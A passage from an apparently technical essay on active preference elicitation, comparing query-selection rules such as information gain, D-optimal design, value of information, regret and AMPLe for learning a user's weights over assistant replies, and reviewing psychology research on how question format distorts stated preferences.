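| 1 | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5, 0.1, 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.3, 0.6, 0.1 | −0.3 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 | −0.2 | −0.5 |

### Halving the possibilities

If the user never made mistakes, each answer would eliminate every candidate who prefers the other reply. P would eliminate two of the four whichever reply she picks. Q would eliminate only one if she picks the first reply, which three of the candidates prefer. *Generalised binary search* picks the query that splits the remaining probability most evenly, so here it picks P.

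*Volume removal* extends this idea to noisy answers. It became popular in robotics, where a person compares two movements of a machine. Let $m_q$ be the probability of answer $q$, averaged over the posterior. The score is the share of the probability that an answer is expected to remove:

$$1 - \sum_q m_q^2$$

The score takes little compute, since the system only has to average the answer probabilities over samples from the posterior. For a choice between two replies, the score peaks at 0.5, when both answers are equally likely. With a noise parameter β of 5, the user picks the first reply with probability 0.537 in P and 0.588 in Q, so P scores 0.497 and Q scores 0.484.

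Suppose the assistant shows her the same reply twice. All four candidates give each copy a probability of 0.5, so this query scores 0.5, more than P or Q. In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) proved that a query made of identical options always reaches the maximum score, even though the answer doesn't change the posterior. They argue that volume removal works in practice only because the search for the best query usually stops at another local optimum.

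Even after exact duplicates are removed from the pool, nearly identical pairs still score well. In an example from Bıyık and colleagues, a robot is learning how fast to reach for a plate, and any speed from 0 to 10 metres per second is equally likely. Under volume removal, it asks whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1, which divides the range in half but is almost impossible to answer. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) found the same pattern in simulated driving and throwing tasks, where volume removal produced pairs of almost equally good or equally bad options.

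*Entropy sampling*, which picks the pair whose predicted probability is closest to 0.5, has the same defect, because the prediction for two identical replies is exactly 0.5.

### Expected information gain

Bıyık and colleagues repair the defect by subtracting the person's own uncertainty. The expected information gain of a query is

$$I = H(q) - \mathbb{E}_w\big[H(q \mid w)\big]$$

where $H$ is the entropy in bits, $-\sum_q p_q \log_2 p_q$. The first term measures how unsure the system is about the answer. The second measures how unsure the person would be, averaged over the weights she might have. The difference equals the average fall in the entropy of the posterior. For two identical replies both terms are 1 bit, so the gain is zero.

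With perfect answers, the second term is zero for both queries, and P gains 1 bit while Q gains 0.81. With β at 5, P gains 0.996 − 0.684 = 0.31 bits and Q gains 0.977 − 0.643 = 0.33, so noise makes Q the more informative query. Candidates 1 and 4 would each pick their preferred reply in Q 92% of the time, and this sharp contrast between them makes up for Q's uneven split.

Information gain takes about as much computation as volume removal. In simulations and in a study with a real robot, Bıyık and colleagues found that it led to faster learning, and users said its questions were easier to answer. The difference in ease was greatest at the start. Later, the remaining candidates resemble one another, and the pairs that best separate them tend to be hard to choose between.

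Both methods choose one question at a time without planning ahead. Bıyık and colleagues prove that, when the system picks from a finite list, this approach needs at most about three times as many questions as the best possible sequence to get 95% of that sequence's information. The proof treats the questions as a set and averages over the answers, so it doesn't directly cover a system that uses each answer to choose the next question.

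They also derive a rule for stopping. The system subtracts a penalty from each question's information gain and stops when no question's gain exceeds its penalty. If the penalty were 0.32 bits per question, the assistant would ask Q but not P. The penalty is hard to set because there's no natural way to convert a person's time into bits.

### D-optimal design

Statisticians had studied a similar problem long before, when deciding which experiments to run. If the posterior is roughly a normal distribution with covariance matrix $\Sigma$, its uncertainty has the shape of an ellipsoid, and a *D-optimal* query is one that shrinks the ellipsoid's volume the most. Stanford's course slides give a formula for comparisons. With the noise parameter written out, it is

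$$\log\big(1 + \beta^2\, p(1-p)\; x^\top \Sigma\, x\big)$$

where $p$ is the predicted probability that the user picks the first reply. The factor $x^\top \Sigma x$ is the variance of the utility difference, so it is large when the replies differ on attributes whose weights are still uncertain. The factor $p(1-p)$ is largest for close calls. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, compare a lopsided pair to a chess game between a world champion and a beginner, which reveals little about either player.

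In the example, the variance is 0.093 for P and 0.132 for Q, and $p(1-p)$ at the average weights is 0.246 for P and 0.241 for Q. The scores are 0.45 and 0.59, so the assistant would ask Q. Half of each score, converted to bits, approximates the information gain. This gives 0.33 for P, close to the exact 0.31, but 0.42 for Q, where the exact figure is 0.33. The approximation assumes a normal distribution, and the example's four separate points are not much like one.

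Shen and colleagues take the formula's value for $p$ from the current model, which may be poor after only a few answers. The formula is fast enough to use even when $x$ contains thousands of a reward model's internal numbers, so developers can use it to choose which pairs annotators should label.

*A-optimal* design minimises the average variance of the weights instead of the ellipsoid's volume, and *G-optimal* design minimises the largest variance among the predictions. All of these criteria count greater precision as an improvement, whether or not anyone will use it.

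### What an answer is worth

Suppose the assistant has to send one of two replies. On a scale from 0 to 12, reply X scores (12, 0, 6) and reply Y scores (6, 6, 6). All four candidates get a utility of 6 from Y. From X they get 7.8, 8.4, 4.2 and 4.8, an average of 6.3, so the assistant should send X if it asks nothing first.

The value of information, which Chajewska and colleagues used to choose their questions, is the expected improvement in this decision from asking first:

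$$\text{VOI} = \mathbb{E}_q\Big[\max_a \mathbb{E}\big[u_w(a) \mid q\big]\Big] - \max_a \mathbb{E}\big[u_w(a)\big]$$

Here $a$ ranges over the replies the assistant could send. With β at 5, the user has a 46% chance of picking the more cautious reply in P. The expected utility of X would then drop to 5.06, so the assistant would send Y and gain 0.94. P is therefore worth 0.46 × 0.94 = 0.43 units of utility. The user has a 41% chance of picking the briefer reply in Q. That would also make the assistant switch to Y, but the gain would be only 0.33, so Q is worth 0.14. Although Q provides more information, P is about three times as useful. Candidates 2 and 3 need different replies but would probably give the same answer to Q.

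The assistant could also show her X and Y and let her choose. Their utilities are far enough apart that she would rarely make a mistake, so this question would be worth almost 0.75 units, the value of knowing her weights exactly. But an assistant usually has to learn her preferences before it knows which replies it will be choosing between, so calculating the value of information requires forecasting future decisions. The system must also find the best option again for every possible answer to every candidate query.

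Looking only one question ahead can also make the assistant stop asking too early. If β is 1 instead of 5, no single answer to P or Q is strong enough to make the assistant switch from X to Y, so both questions have a value of zero and the assistant stops. But asking P twice would be worth 0.06 units, because two answers in favor of caution would change the decision. Planning whole sequences of questions, as in *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*, avoids this problem but takes far more computation.

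### Guarding against the worst case

Craig Boutilier and others developed an approach to elicitation that needs no probabilities. The system keeps a set $W$ of all the weights consistent with the answers so far. It recommends the option whose *maximum regret* is smallest:

$$\min_a \; \max_{w \in W} \; \max_{a'} \; \big[u_w(a') - u_w(a)\big]$$

If the assistant sends X, the worst case is candidate 3, who would have been 1.8 better off with Y. If it sends Y, the worst case is candidate 2, who loses 2.4, so it recommends X. A perfect answer to P would reduce the maximum regret to zero. A perfect answer to Q might leave candidates 1, 2 and 3 all possible, with the maximum regret still at 1.8, so P is the better question. A common shortcut is to ask the person to compare the recommended option with the one that causes its maximum regret, in this case X with Y.

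For weighted sums, the computations reduce to linear programmes, which are fast to solve. But the method handles noisy answers poorly. If the system treats every answer as certain, one mistaken answer permanently removes the true weights from $W$. If it allows for Bradley–Terry errors, no answer rules out any weights, so the maximum regret stays at 1.8 however many questions the assistant asks.

Robotics researchers have combined regret with probabilities. Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, describe a rule that looks for two sets of weights, $w^a$ and $w^b$, that are both plausible but would lead to very different choices. If $\xi^a$ and $\xi^b$ are the best options under each, the system maximises

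$$P(w^a)\,P(w^b)\,\big[u_{w^a}(\xi^a) - u_{w^a}(\xi^b) + u_{w^b}(\xi^b) - u_{w^b}(\xi^a)\big]$$

and asks the person to compare $\xi^a$ with $\xi^b$. In the example the maximum comes from candidates 2 and 3, so the question is again X against Y. The rule requires a quick way to find the best option for any weights. That is easy with a list of replies, but much harder if each set of weights means training a new policy.

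The table compares the scores, with β at 5 unless it says otherwise.

| Rule | What the system must compute | P | Q | Two identical replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volume removal | Average probability of each answer | 0.497 | 0.484 | 0.5 |
| Information gain (bits) | The same, plus the person's own uncertainty | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0 |
| D-optimal design | Covariance of the weights and one predicted probability | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0 |
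| Value of information (utility) | Best decision after each possible answer | 0.43 | 0.14 | 0 |
| Maximum regret left in the worst case, perfect answers (lower is better) | Worst weights for each decision | 0 | 1.8 | 1.8 |

### Learning only what matters

Choosing questions by information gain can waste them on distinguishing between weights, because different weights often lead to the same behaviour. Ellis and colleagues also point out that this method counts a weight that affects only a few options as much as one that affects them all, and that it doesn't account for where the system will use the weights. For example, people may find it easier to compare paragraphs than scientific articles, but the best questions about paragraphs may not reveal the preferences that matter for articles.

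Their solution is to let the designer choose a function $f(w, w')$ that measures how far two sets of weights agree on whatever matters. The system then picks the query that maximises

$$\sum_q \frac{\mathbb{E}_{w,w'}\big[P(q \mid w)\,P(q \mid w')\,f(w,w')\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{w}\big[P(q \mid w)\big]}$$

This is the expected agreement between two random draws from the posterior after the answer. The formula takes both draws from the current posterior, so the system doesn't have to sample again for each query. Suppose $f$ is 1 if two candidates prefer the same reply out of X and Y, and 0 otherwise. Agreement starts at 0.5. Asking P raises it to an expected 0.70 and asking Q to an expected 0.57, so this rule picks P, as the value of information does.

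Ellis and colleagues tested three versions of $f$. One compared predicted answers, another compared rankings, and the third measured the distance between reward functions, ignoring differences that don't affect the best behaviour. In a synthetic task, a simulated assistive robot and a language task, they report improvements of up to 85% over information gain when the learned rewards had to transfer to a new domain. The method uses posterior draws in place of the person's true weights, which are unknown, so any error in the model of how she answers also affects the method.

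### AMPLe, step by step

AMPLe, the system of Oh and colleagues, applies the halving idea to language model replies. It combines this with an unusual way of updating the posterior. Each round has four steps:

1. Draw samples from the current posterior.
2. For every pair in the pool, work out how much probability each answer would have, and show the user the pair whose split is closest to even.
3. After her choice, multiply the probability of every set of weights that prefers the chosen reply by $1-\gamma$, and the probability of every other set by $\gamma$. Then rescale so that the total is one.
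4. Take the most probable weights as the estimate, breaking ties at random.

The update in the third step is a limiting case of a more general formula, in which each set of weights gets the factor

$$(1 - 2\gamma)\,\frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\,\Delta u_w}} + \gamma$$

where $\Delta u_w$ is the chosen reply's lead in utility under those weights. Setting γ to zero gives the usual Bradley–Terry update. AMPLe makes β infinite, which turns the smooth curve into a step, and keeps γ above zero. Suppose γ is 0.2 and the user picks the more helpful reply in P. The four candidates then have probabilities of 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1, regardless of how large their leads were. The error floor γ means that a mistaken answer lowers the probability of the true weights without eliminating them.

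Oh and colleagues justify the step by proving that the usual update can fail to converge on the true weights, even with unlimited answers. Their example is a user with two weights, 0.1 and 0.9, who never makes a mistake. Nearly all the pairs in the pool have an attribute difference of (1, 0), and one has (−4, 1). The system picks pairs at random and assumes β is 1. In the common pairs, the first reply leads by only 0.1, but the user always chooses it. Someone with β at 1 would often choose the other reply when the lead is so small, so her consistent choices push the estimate towards a much larger lead. If there are at least 19 common pairs for each rare one, the estimate ends up at (1, 0), which puts all the weight on the attribute she cares about less.

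The update is misspecified here because it assumes that the user makes frequent errors, when she makes none. If the assumed β matched the user's, and the pool were varied enough to distinguish between sets of weights, the usual update would converge. The theorem concerns randomly chosen pairs, so it doesn't show that the usual update fails when a system chooses its questions actively.

The step is itself limited because it reveals only which reply is better, not by how much. In the same example, it narrows the first weight to between 0 and 0.2 but can never narrow it further. A random point in that range is on average 0.07 away from the true value, although the proof gives the expected error as zero.

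The guarantee for AMPLe itself therefore holds only if the dividing lines between the pool's answers cut the space of weights into small cells and the true weights lie inside one of them. The estimate must also be a cell's single representative point, and γ must exceed the user's highest error rate on any pair in the pool. For a user who follows the Bradley–Terry formula, that rate approaches one half if some pair is nearly tied. With γ that close to one half, an answer hardly changes the posterior.

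Oh and colleagues tested the method on three tasks with simulated users. The first used an assistant's replies, scored for harmlessness, helpfulness and humour. The second used summaries with three attributes, and the third used news summaries with four. For the first two tasks, the table gives the percentage of comparisons that each method still predicted wrongly after 20 answers. "Noisy" means that the simulated user had a β of 5 and made mistakes in roughly 10% of assistant comparisons and 20% of summary comparisons.

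| Pair selection and update | Assistant, perfect user | Assistant, noisy user | Summaries, perfect user | Summaries, noisy user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, usual update | 6.1 | 6.1 | 15.7 | 13.2 |
| Halving, usual update | 4.8 | 5.3 | 25.6 | 25.7 |
| Random, step update | 4.9 | 5.4 | 4.4 | 11.6 |
| Halving, step update (AMPLe) | 0.3 | 3.5 | 0.4 | 5.8 |

On the summaries, halving with the usual update at first did much worse than picking pairs at random. It overtook random selection by the hundredth answer (for the perfect user, its error was 3.1% against random selection's 13.7%), but few people would answer that many questions. Active selection uses the posterior to choose each question, so a fault in the update also affects which questions it asks.

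With four attributes, AMPLe converged within about 20 answers from a perfect user and 40 from a noisy one. Its results changed little when γ varied from 0.1 to 0.3 with a perfect user, while the usual update was sensitive to β when paired with halving.

These tests gave AMPLe an advantage because Oh and colleagues placed the simulated users' true weights where many dividing lines crossed, which is where a method that learns only from those lines is most precise. AMPLe still came first in a broader test with weights from twelve regions. The simulated users also judged replies by the same attribute scores that the system used, so the tests did not cover disagreement about what "harmlessness" or "humour" means.

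### How many questions it takes

Each answer gives at most one bit of information, which sets a minimum number of answers for a person who never makes mistakes. If weights vary in steps of 0.01, there are about 100 possible sets of weights with two attributes, about 5,000 with three and nearly 3 trillion with ten, so the system needs at least 7, 13 and 42 answers respectively. This minimum grows roughly in proportion to the number of free weights, and each further decimal place adds about 3.3 answers per free weight.

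A system can get close to this minimum only if it can always find a pair that splits the remaining possibilities evenly. This is possible in an example from Stanford's slides, where a practitioner chooses between classifiers that trade correct positives against correct negatives. There is only one unknown, so binary search can find it to within ε using a number of questions proportional to log(1/ε).

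Errors that occur at a constant rate, such as slips of the finger, only multiply the number of answers needed. If 10% of answers are wrong at random, each answer carries at most 0.53 bits, so about 24 answers are needed instead of 13.

Bradley–Terry errors increase the number of answers needed much more, because they are most frequent when the two utilities are close, and the system needs those close comparisons for precision. The Fisher information, which limits how precisely answers can determine an unknown, is at most $\beta^2/4$ per answer for the lead in a query like P. With β at 5, estimating that lead to within a standard error of 0.1 takes at least 16 answers, and to within 0.01 at least 1,600. The number of answers therefore grows as 1/ε² instead of log(1/ε).

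Pairs of replies with larger attribute differences require fewer answers. Pairs with six times the difference need only one thirty-sixth as many, provided the two replies are still closely matched overall. Attribute scores have limits, so the differences can't be increased indefinitely.

The slides give an upper limit on the error when a system uses D-optimal design to choose pairs for direct preference optimisation. Under simplifying assumptions, this limit is proportional to $d/\sqrt{n}$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions and $n$ is the number of answers. To guarantee the same accuracy with twice as many dimensions, the system would need four times as many answers.

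Oh et al. don't prove a convergence rate for AMPLe, but they suspect that its error falls exponentially. This is plausible for finding the right cell in a fixed pool, since the utilities in every pair differ by at least some minimum amount. But the error can't keep falling exponentially when the goal is to estimate a Bradley–Terry user's weights ever more accurately.

### Comparisons that decide a treatment

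A Parkinson's patient may need to choose between levodopa and a dopamine agonist, which affect movement, mood, sleep and thinking differently. Clinicians can say which of two outcome profiles is better, but they have little time to do so. In *Targeted Active Learning for Preference-Based Treatment Effects on Multivariate Outcomes*, Giordani, Even and colleagues (2026) choose comparisons by how much the answers would help decide between the treatments.

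Their target, $\Psi_x$, is the probability that a clinician would prefer the outcome of a treated patient with characteristics $x$ to that of a similar patient given the alternative. Treatment is the better choice when $\Psi_x$ is above one half. A comparison's score is its expected information gain about $\Psi_x$, averaged over the patients who will need a treatment decision.

They model the clinician's utility with a Gaussian process. To avoid recomputing the posterior for every candidate question, they approximate $\Psi_x$ by a weighted sum of utility differences, with the largest weights on the outcome pairs that are hardest to rank. The score then depends on the covariance between that sum and the utility difference in the question. If the covariance is zero, so is the score, however uncertain the answer is. For example, if both drugs have the same effect on sleep, learning exactly how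 much sleep matters may not help decide which drug is better.

Giordani and colleagues tested this on 2,000 semi-synthetic patients with 13 outcomes and a simulated clinician. There were 1.37 million possible comparisons between real patients' profiles to choose from. They compared it with random selection, ordinary information gain about the utility function, and *expected predictive information gain* (EPIG), which targets the clinician's answer for each treated and untreated pair separately rather than the average over pairs. In the "strong" scenario, the agonist improved tremor but substantially worsened cognition. In the "tiny" scenario, the two treatments had nearly identical outcomes. The table shows the mean squared error in $\Psi_x$, multiplied by 1,000.

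| Method | Tiny effect, 80 comparisons | Mild effect, 80 | Strong effect, 80 | Strong effect, 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.9 | 10.6 | 24.3 | 11.3 |
| Ordinary information gain | 1.3 | 8.7 | 18.3 | 3.4 |
| EPIG | 1.1 | 5.3 | 6.6 | 0.6 |
| Targeted selection | 1.3 | 2.4 | 1.3 | 0.4 |

Targeting helped most when the treatments really differed and comparisons were scarce. In the mild scenario with 80 comparisons, targeting reduced the regret from choosing the wrong treatment to about a quarter of that under ordinary information gain. By 150 comparisons, regret under EPIG was nearly as low as under targeting. When the treatments were almost equivalent, targeting made no difference.

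The score still measures how much information an answer provides rather than its value for prescribing, so an answer that moves $\Psi_x$ from 0.90 to 0.95 counts as progress even though it wouldn't change any prescription. The method also takes the estimated effects of each drug as given and models a single average clinician. Giordani and colleagues warn that the learned preferences may be less accurate for groups that are rare among the target patients.

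### When near-ties deserve the questions

A developer training a reward model instead needs the model to rank many pairs of replies correctly. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, treat this as finding the sign of the utility difference for every pair in a pool. They argue that G-optimal and D-optimal designs waste labels because these designs depend on how wide the uncertainty interval for a pair's utility difference is, but not on whether the interval includes zero.

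Suppose the system is confident that the utility difference for one pair is between 0.5 and 2.5, and for another between −0.1 and 0.3. The first range is five times as wide, but the better reply is already clear. Zhao and Jun's simple rule picks the pair with the largest *remaining uncertainty*:

$$D(z) - |\hat u(z)|$$

where $\hat u(z)$ is the estimated utility difference for pair $z$ and $D(z)$ is half the width of its confidence interval. The first pair scores 1.0 − 1.5 = −0.5 and the second 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1, so the system asks about the second.

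Zhao and Jun's rule can need far fewer questions than a G-optimal method. Suppose $d$ pairs each depend on a different weight, and the utility difference is 1 in every pair except one, where it is a small ε. A G-optimal method spreads its questions evenly, so every pair gets as many as the near-tie needs, and the total grows as $d/\varepsilon^2$. Zhao and Jun's rule stops asking about the easy pairs early, so its total grows as $d + 1/\varepsilon^2$. With ten pairs and ε at 0.1, the totals are 1,000 for the G-optimal method and 110 for Zhao and Jun's rule, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors.

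Zhao and Jun also present a more elaborate algorithm with a guarantee for any pool. The main term in its label count is within a constant factor of the theoretical minimum, again up to logarithms. The constant depends on the largest utility difference in the pool and is about 19 if that difference is 5. However, the algorithm must first collect a warm-up sample, which by its formula requires more than 50,000 answers even with three dimensions, too many for any individual user to supply. It must also repeat all the questions from its main phase at the end, because the confidence intervals are valid only for questions chosen without looking at the answers. The simple rule skips both stages, and Zhao and Jun report that their methods needed fewer labels than existing ones on real preference datasets.

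Zhao and Jun's objective counts every wrongly ranked pair equally, however small the difference. Someone choosing one response for one user loses only ε by misranking two responses that differ by ε, so asking 1/ε² questions to rank them correctly would be a poor use of her time. But Zhao and Jun argue that identifying the best response isn't enough for a reward model, because it can do that and still rank the others wrongly.

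## What form the question takes

So far, each query has asked the user to choose between two replies, and the system has only had to decide which two to show. It could also ask the user to rank four replies, to score one out of ten, or to say how much shorter a reply would have to be to make up for a missing warning. If people had fixed weights and reported them accurately, every form of question would lead to the same weights, and a designer could use whichever took the least effort. Decision theorists call this assumption *procedure invariance*, and psychologists have known since around 1970 that it often fails.

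### What each form can reveal

| Form | What the answer gives in principle | What the person has to do | Errors it invites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose between two options | Which side of a dividing line the weights are on | Weigh all the differences together | Slips near ties, extra weight on the most important attribute |
| Rank several options | The order of every pair among them | Keep all the options in mind | Careless ordering in the middle |
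| Rate an option | An order, and how far apart the options are | Use a scale consistently | Scores that depend on what else is in the set |
| State weights | The weights themselves | Know the weights, and the range each one refers to | Ignoring the range, overweighting attributes listed in detail |
| Swing weighting | Weights for a stated range | Compare going from worst to best on one attribute with doing so on another | Adjusting too little for the range |
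| Matching | An exact rate of exchange between two attributes | Produce a number that makes two options equal | Protest answers, numbers pulled towards a starting point |
| Judge a single attribute | How the person understands that attribute, but not its weight | Ignore everything else | Calling the preferred reply better on every attribute |
| Explain a choice | Which attributes the person noticed, including any missing from the list | Put reasons into words | Reasons that sound good but didn't decide the choice |

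When a user chooses between two replies, her answer gives an inequality between the weights. In the rice example, picking reply A over reply B implies that $2w_{\text{helpfulness}} + 3w_{\text{brevity}} > 6w_{\text{caution}}$, unless she picked A by mistake. Matching asks her instead what score would make the two replies equally good, which gives an equation. If she says that raising B's brevity score from 4 to 6 would make it as good as A, then $2w_{\text{helpfulness}} + w_{\text{brevity}} = 6w_{\text{caution}}$. Since the weights add up to one, a second match involving a different trade-off would determine all three, while choices only narrow them down. The drawback of matching is that she has to come up with the number herself.

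Four replies can be ranked in 24 orders, so a ranking carries up to 4.6 bits of information, while a choice between two replies carries at most one. The ranking also implies the results of six pairwise comparisons, but the person didn't make six separate judgments, and a system that counts them as six independent answers will be overconfident. A safer model treats the ranking as three choices in a row: the best of four, then the best of the remaining three, then the better of the last two.

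The question types in the last two rows of the table are best used alongside comparisons. Asking "which of these is more cautious?" would show that a user takes caution to mean not alarming people, before the system misinterprets her choices. Asking why she chose a reply could reveal that she dislikes jokes, even if the list has no entry for humour.

### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

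The best-known evidence that a question's form affects the answer comes from gambling. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, paired bets with about the same expected value. One bet in each pair offered a high chance of a modest prize, and the other offered a lower chance of a large one. People first chose which bet they would rather play, then priced each bet separately.

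Lichtenstein and Slovic asked a college student to choose between a safe bet, with a 35 in 36 chance of winning 400 points, and a long shot, with an 11 in 36 chance of winning 1,600. Both carried small losses otherwise. He chose the safe bet all three times. When he then priced the bets, he valued the safe bet at 400 points each time and the long shot at 500, 650 and 550. He said he was satisfied with his bids and choices. If he acted on them, someone could sell him the long shot for 550 points, swap it for the safe bet, and buy that back for 400, leaving him 150 points poorer with no bet.

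| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in the analysis | 173 | 66 | 14 |
| Pairs of bets | 6 | 49 | 6 |
| Price asked for | Lowest selling price | Highest buying price | Lowest selling price |
| Bets actually played | No | No | Yes |
| Chose the safe bet but priced the long shot higher, as a share of safe choices | 83% | 51% | 56% |
| Chose the long shot but priced the safe bet higher, as a share of long-shot choices | 6% | 27% | 11% |

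Carelessness alone would produce reversals in both directions at similar rates. In the first experiment, 127 of the 173 people reversed every time they had chosen the safe bet. They did prefer the safe bet when they chose it. On a four-point scale, the strength of that preference averaged 3.10 when they later reversed and 3.06 when they didn't.

In *The Construction of Preference*, Slovic recounts how Grether and Plott set out in 1979 to discredit preference reversal. They used stronger incentives, had economists run the sessions and let participants declare indifference, but still found the effect. Others eventually eliminated it in experimental markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency, none of which a preference questionnaire has.

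The usual explanation is that people who set a price start from the amount they could win and adjust downwards too little, while choosing gives them no such starting point. Later work supports this. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman traced nearly two-thirds of reversals to people overpricing the long shot, and only a tenth to circular preferences. When the prizes were things like cinema passes, which aren't in the same unit as a price, reversals fell from 41% to 24%. Reversals also occur when the outcomes are certain. When people were offered $1,600 in a year and a half or $2,500 in five years, 74% chose the earlier payment, but 75% put a higher price on the later one.

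This suggests caution with any question whose answer is measured in the same unit as one of the attributes being compared. If an assistant asks "how many extra words would you accept for a warning?", the user may think mostly about length because the answer is a number of words.

In three experiments by Mellers, Ordonez and Birnbaum (1992), people ranked gambles differently when they rated how attractive each one was than when they said how much they would pay for it. Changing the mix of good and poor gambles changed how far apart the answers were but hardly changed their order. This is a reason for a system that learns from ratings to rely more on their order than on the gaps between them.

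### Choosing against one's own point of indifference

The problem also appears without money or gambling. Slovic had people match two options so that they were equally good, and later choose between them. The options were, for example, baseball players described by batting average and home runs. If the match was accurate, the choices should have split about evenly. Instead, people tended to choose the option that was better on the more important attribute, a pattern called the *prominence effect*. *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice* (Tversky, Sattath and Slovic, 1988) developed the idea that an attribute's weight depends on the task.

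In *The prominence effect in health-care priority setting* (2022), Persson, Erlandsson and colleagues asked 1,217 Swedish adults to act as health-care decision makers. In one scenario, a cancer treatment cost a million kronor per patient and killed 1% of patients during treatment, while an otherwise identical one killed nobody. Participants filled in the cost of the second treatment that would make the two equally attractive. Later in the survey, they saw the same pair again, with their own figure included, and had to choose one.

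They chose the safer treatment 90% of the time, and 94% of the time in a second scenario about a spinal operation. Specialists in health-care priorities did so 81% and 86% of the time. A Bradley–Terry model with β = 1, fitted to the cancer choices, would put the safer treatment's utility 2.2 units above the other's, whereas the same people's matches imply that the two are equal.

The preregistered analysis excluded anyone who priced the safer treatment no higher than the risky one, which removed 557 of the 1,217 people from the cancer scenario. Persson and colleagues think most of these people were protesting against putting a price on life. This is a reason for caution about matching questions, since nearly half of an adult sample didn't give a usable number. The design also offered a treatment with no risk, which may have strengthened the effect, and it doesn't measure how much more than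 their stated figure people would have accepted.

Other forms of question vary in how much they favour the prominent attribute, the one that matters most. According to *Strategy Compatibility, Scale Compatibility, and the Prominence Effect*, choices and judgments of how strongly one prefers an option favour it most, matching and cash values favour it least, and rating scales fall in between. *Goal-Based Construction of Preferences* proposes that these differences come from the purpose of the task, because telling options apart draws attention to the prominent attribute and making them equal does not.

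None of this establishes which answer is the true preference. If caution is the attribute people find easiest to defend, comparisons may produce a more cautious assistant than matching would, and neither result is obviously wrong. If the system will later choose between replies, comparisons at least resemble that decision. A designer can also ask a few questions in a second form. If the two sets of answers imply different weights, the system should treat its estimate as less certain than either set alone would suggest.

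### Weights that ignore the range

If a system asks users to state weights directly, a question like "How important is brevity?" has no definite answer until they know how much the available replies differ in length. Suppose a user would give up one point of caution to save 100 words. If the replies run from 100 to 500 words and from 4 to 8 on caution, going from worst to best is worth the same on both attributes, so the weights are 0.5 and 0.5. If the replies run only from 100 to 200 words and the caution range stays the same, the gain in brevity is worth a quarter as much, and the weights should be 0.2 and 0.8. A user who still answers 0.5 and 0.5 is implying that saving 100 words is worth four points of caution.

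People who state directly how important an attribute is barely adjust its weight when its range changes. *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis* (Monat, 2009) collects results on a *range sensitivity index*, which is 1 if people adjust their weights as much as they should and 0 if they don't adjust at all. *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* (Fischer, 1995) compared three methods. The index was 0.12 when people stated importance directly, 0.62 for swing weighting, and between 0.63 and 0.78 when they made explicit trade-offs. The trade-off method had its own bias, giving the most important attribute more weight than the other two methods did.

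Monat illustrates this with a buyer who gives price a weight of 0.7, and fuel economy, performance and style 0.1 each. The three cars cost $16,100, $16,000 and $15,900. Many analysts rescale each attribute so that the worst option scores 0 and the best scores 10, which turns a trivial $200 difference in price into the full ten points. The cheapest car then wins with 7.0 points, although it has the worst fuel economy and style and is no better than the others on performance. The most expensive car, which is best on everything except price, gets 3.0. With a full correction for the range, the weight on price drops to 0.18 and the most expensive car wins by 8.2 to 1.8. With a correction of 0.62, about what swing weighting achieved, the cheapest car still wins by 5.1 to 4.9.

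Monat's remedy is to let people state importance but to fix each scale by the best and worst values they can imagine, instead of by the options at hand. This fits evidence that people have a customary range in mind. In five of six experiments by Beattie and Baron, weights did not change with the range, and the exception used made-up scales that participants couldn't relate to anything familiar. For an assistant, though, such a scale only works if the user and the scoring system use the same extremes, so that a 10 for caution means the same to both.

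Inferring weights from judgments of whole options seems to reduce people's insensitivity to attribute ranges. In *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, von Nitzsch and Weber found that people adjusted their weights too little when ranges changed under both methods tested, but the shortfall was smaller when a regression extracted the weights than when people stated ratios directly.

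### Splitting an attribute in two

Stated weights also depend on how finely the list divides each objective. Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988), in *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, gave people three objectives, described by three, four, five or six attributes in total. Objectives described in more detail received significantly more weight. Again, methods that derived the weights from judgments of whole options showed a somewhat smaller effect.

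Later researchers questioned how general this is. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1998), in *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees*, objected that averages over a large group don't describe any individual and tend towards equal weights anyway. *Behavioral and procedural consequences of structural variation in value trees* reports an experiment in which splitting could raise or lower an attribute's weight. It suggests that the numbers people give mostly reflect how they rank the attributes, and only partly how much each one matters to them.

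When weights are calculated from a ranking, splitting an attribute in two can raise or lower its total weight. Suppose a user's true weights for three attributes are 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, but she only ranks them, giving three points to the first, two to the second and one to the third. Dividing by the total gives weights of 0.50, 0.33 and 0.17. If the least important attribute is split into two equal halves and she ranks all four, the halves tie for last place and get 1.5 points each out of ten, so their combined weight rises from 0.17 to 0.30. If the most important attribute is split instead, each half has a true weight of only 0.20, so the halves again tie for last place and their combined weight falls from 0.50 to 0.30.

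*Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases* gives a related explanation, that people start from equal weights and adjust too little. Splitting an attribute would then always increase its total weight, as long as its parts are listed alongside the other attributes. This explanation fitted the weights that employees of an electric utility gave to environmental and economic goals, and analysts can use it to estimate and correct the bias.

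Splitting matters for the attribute lists that language models write, because those lists contain near-duplicates. If a list has both "includes warnings" and "mentions risks", a user who sets a slider for each may give caution far more weight than she intended. A system that infers weights from her comparisons avoids this, because the user never sets the weights.

### Why informative questions can be hard

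The evidence so far favours comparisons of whole options, but these have a weakness when active elicitation chooses the pairs. It gives higher scores to pairs that are nearly tied and to pairs that differ on attributes with uncertain weights. The highest-scoring pair may therefore have many small advantages on each side that nearly cancel out.

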